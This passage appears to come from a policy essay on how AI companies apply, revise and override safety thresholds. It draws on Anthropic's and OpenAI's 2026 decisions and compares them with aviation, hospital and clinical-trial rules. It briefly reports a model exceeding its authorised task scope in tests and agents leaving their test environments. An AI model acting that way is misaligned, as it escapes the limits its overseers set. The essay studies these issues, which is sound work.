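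OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before the release of a High model. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have waited for evidence that the model had reached that level before adding them. Instead, it launched the agent with monitoring of biology requests and a process for suspending accounts that misused it.

OpenAI had warned in June that its coming models would probably reach the High level, and its safeguards were ready when the agent launched. The rating therefore caused no visible delay. Anthropic had taken the same step two months earlier, so OpenAI risked little embarrassment by admitting the danger and might have looked careless if it had not.

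Good judgement would also look like this, because preparing safeguards early makes the eventual response easier. But the case is a weak test of how OpenAI behaves under pressure. A harder test would be a model that could launch before its safeguards are ready.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic used to present its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its protections kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic removed this language on 24 February 2026.

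Anthropic kept its commitment to the ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It turned more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments".

The change was especially large for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it dropped both that threshold and the requirement to make an affirmative case. At the higher threshold that remained, it promised only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

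Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic changed its default. It used to start from strong protections and could lower them if its rivals lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the new rule therefore leads to weaker protections than the old one would have.

#### Karnofsky's reasons

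Karnofsky thought the old policy was badly designed. The slowdown it implied at the higher thresholds might have lasted for years, and he did not think Anthropic should slow down alone while less careful developers carried on. He said the rewrite was not a reaction to high risk from current models or to a sudden loss of hope in regulation.

Karnofsky also objected to rigid promises in general. If a company makes a promise that later looks unreasonable, its staff may follow the wording but ignore the purpose, or come to resent safety work. He accepted that pausing alone might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he did not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance, partly because of the pressure he had seen on staff.

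Karnofsky said he had never expected policies like this to cause a substantial voluntary pause. He had hoped companies would try out protections that governments could later require. METR's original proposal also allowed a developer to continue if others were racing ahead.

#### The critics' case

Many people had understood the policy differently. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that none had said it depended on what other companies did. Others complained that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then promise itself. They added that some people had made career decisions because of that promise.

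Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he couldn't recall hearing such assurances firsthand, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what.

The critics also argued that Anthropic's promise to pause adds nothing if the company can change the policy whenever its leaders think a pause is unwise. Anthropic would then pause only when its leaders thought it wise, which it could have done without any policy.

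This criticism goes a little too far, because a company loses trust when it publicly withdraws a promise. It will keep a promise to add a filter if the filter would hurt it less than the lost trust, even if its leaders would rather not add it. But it will withdraw a promise to pause if pausing would hurt it more than the lost trust and its leaders see little benefit in pausing. That is close to what happened at Anthropic, which built and kept its biological safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause. The critics seem right about the pause commitment, but wrong if they mean that the whole policy was empty.

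They also have a point about the timing. Anthropic published the rewrite in the same month that it said it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the automated-research threshold. However, the requirement closest to taking effect was the affirmative case, and Anthropic had just written a sabotage report to that standard. Anthropic removed the pause commitment as it came closer to applying, but before it did. Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year, so he was not reacting to a particular test result.

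Karnofsky's own account makes clear that pressure played a part in the decision, but that doesn't make it unreasonable. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite, then warmed to it because the alternatives seemed worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used an exception to avoid pausing. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

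### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic could have used an exception in a footnote to its policy. In the policy's first version, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own protections, but it said it would also invest significantly in making the case for government action.

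Other developers have similar clauses:

- **OpenAI:** in April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- **Google DeepMind:** in the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
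- **Meta:** its 2025 framework asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that only matches one already available would not, so the comparison with rivals is part of the threshold.

These clauses rest on the marginal-risk argument, which can be sound for a single company. But they also give a company's staff a second thing to misjudge, their rivals' safeguards. The staff can't inspect those safeguards, and finding them weak would free the company to launch.

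The condition may also be easy to meet. If a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 20% chance of lagging behind, the chance that at least one does is about 67%, rising to about 89% with ten rivals. A clause that depends on the least careful developer will therefore apply most of the time in an industry with many developers, unless the company must also show that this developer's model adds real danger.

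To discourage casual use of the exception, METR's 2023 proposal called for any developer that invoked it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Few executives would want to say that. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was too strong, because a company that was unsure whether its scaling was still safe could not honestly make that statement.

Rivals can also raise standards. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Because of the cost condition, this promise probably won't lead to a pause.

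### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a danger its policy had no threshold for. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The old policy had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that the February version removed even that reference.

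Anthropic gave access to the model only to about a dozen large partners, and to around forty other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

A temporary restriction suits this danger well. Once engineers have repaired a security hole, a model that can find it does less harm, so even a few months' delay can lower L permanently. A delay would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can repair the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

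Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gained publicity, because calling a model too capable to sell widely is very effective advertising. The company therefore had commercial reasons both for and against restricting the model, and its decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if the company had only lost sales. Still, Anthropic acted before any known attack with the model, which is hard to explain by complacency or by a reaction to a recent disaster.

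### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra was at that level, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. A Critical rating required adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI had already paused some internal work on Astra in August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, less than four weeks after it first said it could not rule out the highest level in its framework.

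Recency may have contributed, since the breach of Hugging Face was only weeks old. The Critical rating is evidence against strong pressure to deny that a threshold has been reached. But OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model, and its decision that they were let the rollout begin two days after the rating. When a threshold determination no longer decides whether a company can launch, the pressure may move to the safeguards assessment. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

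None of this proves that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. The company had known since at least early August that it might need them, and a model with filters can be much safer than the version the testers received. Outsiders would need the results of attacks on the filters to know whether four weeks was enough.

OpenAI gave up more in its next decision. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The concern was more about whether the model would stay within the limits of its task than about what it could do.

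OpenAI has not announced any new finding about whether GPT-6.1 Astra reached a threshold. Its framework also covers safeguards against misaligned models at the higher capability levels, so it may have required the delay. The company has not published enough to show whether it did.

OpenAI gave up a planned October release of its most advanced model. This is probably the best counterexample in the record to the simplest account of organisational pressure, which would predict a launch. The decision was easier because OpenAI still had a strong product in the original Astra, which it had begun selling only weeks earlier. Repeated embarrassments involving its agents since July also made it easier, because another breach could have brought lawsuits and regulation. Even a company that considered only the harm to itself might have made the same decision.

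### Anthropic's two delays in November 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed one delay to the start of training for a future model and another to the release of models that Anthropic had already built.

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

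Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because it found its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Some reports confuse the six-week training delay with a pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about releases in full but opens by describing the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay correctly in the text but elsewhere calls it a pause in the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between the two.

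Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for holding back releases and for delaying pretraining. It held back releases after finding a specific weakness in its safeguards, which is how an evaluation is supposed to lead to a response. When it delayed pretraining, it cited no test result or incident, and Amodei said the purpose was to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

#### The hold on releases

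Anthropic has not published the standard its classifiers failed to meet or the dates of the hold. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold must have begun after that date, ended before it, or not covered those models. Amodei called the delays to commercial release and internal use "costly" but gave no figure.

If his account is accurate, this was a sound decision. A weak classifier is a known problem with a known fix, and a short delay sets Anthropic back much less than a pause of unknown length. Competitors also can't easily exploit such a delay for long.

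#### The delay to pretraining

No threshold required the delay to pretraining. Anthropic seemed close to its automated-research threshold, but under the February rewrite, crossing it would have committed the company to pursuing its roadmap goals rather than stopping training.

According to the television station WPXI, Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

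The change in staffing may set Anthropic back more than the change of date. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. These people would otherwise be making the next model more capable. A company that wanted only good publicity could have changed the date without moving them.

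Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. We can't infer from this what the delay will cost, because other news may have moved the price. According to Nolan, unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The decision could reflect good judgement, because the best time to improve security is before the company creates weights that are more worth stealing. It could also reflect a wish to repair Anthropic's reputation. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The influence of recent events is harder to assess. Amodei denied that any specific incident had prompted the delay, but there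 had been many incidents that summer and autumn.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The old policy at least named capabilities that would lead to a pause, whereas the new promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and biased judgement would affect those beliefs.

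### The costliest responses were mostly voluntary

| Decision | Finding | Did the policy require it? | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Yes | Classifiers and security work |
| ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Arguably not | Monitoring and enforcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No cyber threshold existed | No | General sales |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cyber | Yes | Some paused work, limited cyber access |
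| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Unclear | A planned flagship release |
| Anthropic's release hold | Classifiers below its own standard | Unclear | Some later launches |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None announced | No | At least six weeks, over 100 staff moved |

When a policy clearly required a response, the company could mostly meet the requirement with filters and restricted access. The delay to pretraining and the restriction of Mythos Preview were voluntary, and no public document shows that OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

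One explanation is that companies write policies they can follow without giving up too much, and rewrite them when that changes. Another is that thresholds written in advance missed the dangers that mattered most in 2026, such as agents that leave their test environments, and leaders sensibly responded anyway. Both are probably true. An observer who knew only the thresholds and test scores would have predicted these decisions badly.

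Complacency explains few of these decisions, partly because they were all decisions to respond. A complacent company would release its model and announce nothing unusual. If developers publicise every response but say little about models they judged to be just below a threshold, these cases could be nearly all the close calls of the period or a small fraction. We therefore can't tell from the record how often companies miss dangerous models.

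The delays are also hard to verify. Anthropic said it had moved pretraining from November to January, but outsiders don't know whether the company would have been ready in November. If its chips or data had been late, the safety work might have delayed pretraining by only a week or two. OpenAI could also have had commercial or technical reasons to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no evidence that either company misled anyone about this, but both choose which dates and reasons to publish.

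Published risk reports help only if companies write them in good faith. thezvi values Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, which have sometimes revealed embarrassing facts, but thinks a determined company could probably game any report a law specified. He points out that Anthropic already has separate frameworks for California's SB-53 and for its own policy.

When a company quietly declines to declare that a threshold has been crossed, outsiders normally see no evidence of that decision. The automated-research threshold is a partial exception, because METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it. METR reached that view after reading the private version of the company's Risk Report, which most outsiders can't see.

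## Rules fixed before the result is known

If a company decides in March what test score would delay a September launch, it doesn't yet know whether its model will reach that score. By September, the people whose revenue targets depend on the launch know the result. People who write the rule in March may still be biased, but they have less idea which rule would suit the company best.

People who disagree about the danger can also accept the same rule. Painter (2025) argued in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that people who think dangerous capabilities are very far away shouldn't mind an if-then commitment, because it will never require anything unless they are wrong, in which case the company has already worked out how to respond. Painter, METR's policy director, had also seen such policies lead companies to put more staff and money into security, since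 unfinished security work might one day delay the next model.

The argument for fixing rules in advance is strongest when the company writes them long before the result, because a developer usually has a fair idea how its next model will score. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard only eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. People must also follow a rule when it goes against their interests, and other fields have much longer records than AI of whether they do.

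### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines define a stable approach by criteria such as speed and rate of descent, which an aircraft must meet by a set height above the runway. If it doesn't, the pilots are supposed to go around, meaning they climb away and try again.

Pilots rarely follow the policy of abandoning a landing (a "go-around") when the approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those lead to a go-around. At those rates, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and pilots would break the policy in 388 of them and follow it in 12.

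Unstable approaches are much more dangerous than stable ones. Slides in ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* show that 48% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, follow an unstable approach. If the 4% rate of unstable approaches comes from similar flights, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. But excursions are so rare that a pilot can land from unstable approaches for years without having one. Each safe landing then seems to confirm that the rule is too strict, as in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses.

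Some of these pilots may be right to land. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* acknowledges that going around has its own risks. A crew that is slightly too fast at the set height may also slow down within seconds. The criteria also miss many dangerous landings. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports the foundation's finding that going around could have prevented 83% of excursions, but in just over half of all excursions, the approach was fully stable and the aircraft became unstable only during the landing. An AI company that makes its determination once, just before release, could also miss a danger that appears later, for example when someone builds a better scaffold for the model.

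According to AIN (2017), the study behind these figures blamed both pilots' decisions and weak oversight by managers. The ICAO slides add that crews have to believe in the policy. These causes probably reinforce each other, because pilots have little reason to believe in a rule if managers do nothing when almost everyone breaks it.

### Nurses who don't call

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which ward staff are supposed to call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other vital signs cross a written limit. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how well staff do this. In nine of the studies, staff called late or not at all for 21% to 57% of the patients who met the criteria. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

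In one study, the most common reason for not calling the emergency team was that bedside staff believed they had the situation under control. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76% said they would alert the responsible doctor before the team, and 15% mentioned fear of criticism. Rodney Rocha showed the same deference at NASA when he didn't send his email about Columbia.

In a study by Boniatti and colleagues, 62% of patients with a delayed call died within 30 days, compared with 42% of the others. The delay may not have caused all of the difference, since staff may hesitate more over patients who are already very ill or whose symptoms are confusing.

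Tirkkonen and colleagues compared ordinary hospital wards with wards that had automated monitors, where staff recorded vital signs far more completely. Failures to call for help were more common among patients with automated monitoring, at 81% compared with 53%. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because researchers can count a failure only if someone recorded the abnormal reading. Still, an AI company that runs more tests may collect more warnings without acting on more of them.

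In a hospital studied by Calzavacca and colleagues, the share of late calls fell from 40% to 22% over roughly the system's first five years, which suggests that staff can learn to follow such a rule. The criteria also commonly allow staff to call the team because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no such rule, but an AI company could adopt one by letting any tester order a deep dive without a score to justify it.

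### When to stop a trial

Researchers running a clinical trial want to know early if a drug is working or killing people. But checking repeatedly and stopping at the first statistically significant result makes a false positive more likely. If the drug has no effect, the chance of a false positive is 5% with one check at the usual significance threshold and 14% with five evenly spaced checks.

In 1979, the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming proposed a solution in which researchers choose a stopping boundary before the trial begins. The boundary is very strict early on and relaxes as data accumulate. With five checks, stopping at the first requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while stopping at the last requires one that chance would produce about once in 24. The total risk of a false positive across all five checks stays at 5%.

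In a clinical trial, an independent committee usually sees the results as they come in, while the doctors running the trial do not. This separation mattered in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and it seemed obvious that this would save lives. In April 1989 the trial's committee recommended stopping both drugs. In the published results, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

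A likely reason that pilots and nurses often don't act when the committee did is that they have to apply the rule to their own work, in the middle of it, against the expectations of colleagues. Pilots can also continue an approach without deciding anything, because they are already landing. A trial committee meets in order to decide whether to continue, and its members have not spent years on the drug. Cost doesn't explain the difference, because a go-around usually takes some fuel and a few minutes, whereas stopping a trial can end the profits from a drug.

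One famous success doesn't show how often trial committees follow their boundaries, and they generally treat them as strong advice rather than orders. The committees also have a great advantage over AI evaluators, because a randomised trial measures the harm directly. But an AI determination could resemble a committee meeting more than an aircraft landing. It takes days or weeks and produces documents, and a company can require someone to sign a decision to continue. The main difference is that the people who sign at AI companies are also responsible for the product.

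### How good are overrides?

A company that follows its rule still needs to know whether its experts would do better without it. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

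Experts could still do better by following the formula most of the time and overriding it when they know something it leaves out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined this in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

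People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues looked at output where they had data and found no sign that these managers were choosing people who worked better while they were there.

These findings are less useful to AI developers than they look, because researchers fit such formulas to many cases with known outcomes, and nobody has records of enough dangerous models to do the same. The hiring study is still a warning against overriding rules case by case. Managers presumably had a reason for each exception, and no single exception was obviously a mistake, so the problem became visible only when somebody compared many of them.

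In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. AI evaluators will also learn facts that justify an override. For example, they might discover that the grading software marked wrong answers as right, or that the model had memorised the test questions.

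The worked example shows how to tell a broken leg from an excuse. After a flag, the probability of danger was 17%, and the action point was 5%. To bring the probability down to 5%, new information has to be at least four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A serious fault in the grading software might well pass this test, since it removes the reason for believing the flag. The team's general sense that the model is unimpressive probably wouldn't, because people can easily have the same sense about a dangerous model.

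### Thresholds and safety margins

The simplest proposal for AI is to settle the threshold while designing the test. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that experts should be able to agree on whether a model has passed a threshold, and that any debate about the threshold belongs in the design phase. In their example, an official worries that software developers at a power plant or similar site might use AI to attack it. The threshold could be that the model writes malicious code that can spread through the site's network and is highly likely to evade standard security software.

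Fixing the threshold in advance limits motivated reasoning, because a team can't respond to a bad score by changing the threshold. It also prevents the threshold from shifting as people get used to more capable models. But people can still disagree about what "high probability" means, so a team would do better to write down a number, such as 80%. Gekker and colleagues offer their advice as practitioners and do not test whether it improves decisions.

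A good threshold can also become outdated as models improve. Painter described METR's attempt to build research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected developers to find it increasingly hard to argue that their models lacked a capability, and suggested that some thresholds might have to depend on other evidence, such as incident reports or how people use the model.

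Developers will have to revise their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. He argued that waiting for rigorous research could take decades, and that critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is sensible, but a company that may revise a rule at any time hasn't really decided anything in advance. It could keep most of the benefit of both revision and advance commitment by applying a stricter rule immediately, but a looser one only to models it has not yet begun to test.

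A safety margin puts a warning line below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, incomplete elicitation can hide up to 6 points, and each new model gains at most 8. A warning line at 66 then gives the company one model's notice, because a model scoring below 66 has a true ability below 72, and its successor's true ability will be below 80. The margin protects against rushed testing and gives engineers time to build safeguards before a launch depends on them.

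*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed such a line, an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, in 2025. A company can admit this fairly easily because a warning does it little harm. But if several models pass the line and nothing follows, staff will probably stop paying attention to it. The margin also fails if a model gains 20 points at once.

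### Proof of safety as the default

A rule-out standard requires a team to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, instead of requiring anyone to prove that the model is dangerous. This is the best protection against bias when results are ambiguous, because a team can't meet the standard just by finding comforting explanations for an alarming result. On the night before Challenger's launch, the same standard would have favoured the engineers who opposed launching but lacked the cold-weather data to prove it was unsafe.

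The standard starts to fail when tests saturate, because once a developer can no longer rule out a capability in any new model, the response applies to every model, safe or dangerous. This is tolerable if the response is only a minor burden. If experts' estimates of the danger range from 3% to 15%, a filter with an action point of 2% is worth adding whichever expert is right, so the company can add it without resolving their disagreement. A pause with an action point of 25% isn't justified by any of their estimates, and a company that had promised one would be under great pressure to declare the capability absent.

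The worst dangers may justify a pause at a much lower probability than lesser ones, so requiring proof of danger before every pause may be too strict, even if it is sensible to require proof of safety before leaving out filters. If a pause would avoid a loss of 500 rather than 20, its action point falls from 25% to 1%, and the grey zone becomes a reason to pause. People who disagree about the default for pauses may in fact disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

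A rule-out standard also needs a rule for when the response ends. Otherwise, a company that can never prove its model safe must either keep the safeguard forever or drop it based on the judgement it was trying to avoid.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme meant to address pressure from rivals. A developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers. They all pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and stop publishing related research. Work resumes once the developers have analysed the capability and put adequate precautions in place.

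Alaga and Schuett describe four ways a pause could work: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree beforehand to pause together, hire one auditor for all their models, or be required by law to pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing to this is much easier than saying which capabilities are dangerous enough, a question Alaga and Schuett leave open.

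The threshold is especially hard to set because one false alarm pauses the whole industry. If the industry tests twelve safe models a year and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one needless pause. Raising the threshold until the chance per model is 0.5% lowers this to about 6%, but the test will then miss more of the dangerous models. An evaluator might also be even more reluctant to report a positive finding that would halt a whole industry.

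Enforcement is weak in the voluntary version, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A shared auditor might reduce the legal problem, since the companies would not have to deal with one another directly.

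### Waiting periods

A waiting period applies whether or not anyone finds a danger. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment and security can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*.

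Because the wait applies whatever the tests show, nobody gains by softening the results. The wait also gives slow tests time to finish, but two weeks is short for this. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, and METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks. A 90-day wait would be long enough for both, but a 60-day wait would end before an assessment as long as METR's was finished.

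How much a wait slows progress also depends heavily on its length. Suppose a new generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends entirely on help from the last one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between work that makes models more capable and exempt work on safety. This is a serious weakness, since some work, such as building better tools for finding bugs, helps with both. Outsiders also can't check whether the company waited unless evaluators inside it see the records. The legal version of the wait would apply only to a *much* more capable model, so somebody would have to judge whether a model met that standard. A company could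 avoid the wait by persuading itself that a large step was small, or by taking several small steps instead.

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky thinks strict rules can damage the assessment they depend on. The pressure he described at Anthropic came from a rule that would have required a pause if the company found certain capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he adds that the most demanding requirements didn't help Anthropic prepare. It seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

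His solution was to separate the assessment from its consequences. Anthropic's Risk Reports now describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and do not have to show that the company has met a standard. A separate roadmap sets the goals for safety work. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

The objection is strong when the response is a long pause. An evaluator who knows that an honest answer could cripple the company is in a bad position to give one, and the rewrite probably does make honesty easier. But it does so partly by making the answer matter less. A company can publish an accurate Risk Report that puts the danger at 17% without committing itself to anything.

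Karnofsky's evidence also comes from one company, and people don't always follow a requirement just because it is achievable. Any competent crew can go around, and any nurse can telephone the team, but they don't always do so. Karnofsky credits the old policy with success on the filters for weapons questions. That requirement was achievable, but the company had also announced it publicly, and a senior officer followed it up across departments. Pilots seem to lack this kind of follow-up. His experience is therefore a reason not to attach enormous consequences to a single finding, but a much weaker reason to avoid firm rules.

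### Keeping rules without the pressure

A developer can reduce the pressure by splitting one large response into several smaller ones. It might add filters when the probability of danger passes 2%, restrict access at 10% and pause at 25%. Suppose an honest estimate would be 27%, and pressure lowers it to 19%. A developer with a single rule requiring all three responses at 25% would do nothing. Under the graded rule, it would wrongly avoid the pause but still add the filters and restrict access. Graded rules create more thresholds to argue over, but less depends on each argument. Their weakness is that a developer may take the easier steps promptly and always find a reason to stop before the hardest one.

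Requiring written reasons for every override addresses that weakness. Anthropic staff were already more careful about loosening filters because they knew they would have to explain the change in the next safeguards report. But people are good at finding reasons for what they want to do, as Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests, so a free-form explanation is a weak safeguard. The record should include the probability of danger before and after the override, the new evidence that changed it, and a date for checking whether the reason held up. Developers should not need such a record to go further than the rule requires, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because the pressure to release is usually the greater danger.

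A log of overrides will take time to become useful because an AI company makes only a few determinations a year. Hoffman and colleagues could compare managers who had made many hiring decisions. Regulators or researchers could learn faster by pooling several companies' logs, if the companies agreed to share them.

Graded responses and written reasons leave developers afraid of losing to a rival. Only a rule that binds every developer removes that fear, because obeying it puts a developer at less of a disadvantage. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that failed safety requirements.

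If a law set the thresholds, companies would lobby over them, so some of the pressure would move to when legislators write the rule. thezvi worries that compulsory tests and audits might still be too weakly enforced. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and legislators would be slow to correct a badly chosen threshold. They could reduce this delay by writing the procedure into law, such as who must be told about a positive finding and how long a company must wait, and letting a regulator update the thresholds.

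A company's own rules may be enough for filters and restricted access if somebody checks that staff follow them. They are less likely to be enough for long pauses. Anthropic kept its promise about filters but withdrew the one about pausing, and Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down much because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, companies will abandon a rule requiring a long pause before it applies, unless the rule is a law.

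## Changing who judges and how

Even under the strictest rule, somebody has to decide whether a model has met the conditions. A company can give part of that decision to outsiders who gain nothing from a launch, or it can keep the same people and change how they judge. The strongest evidence for using outsiders comes from an experiment with Indian factories.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

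Under the old system's safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one usually cost, and some auditors probably did not take the readings at all.

In the new system, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

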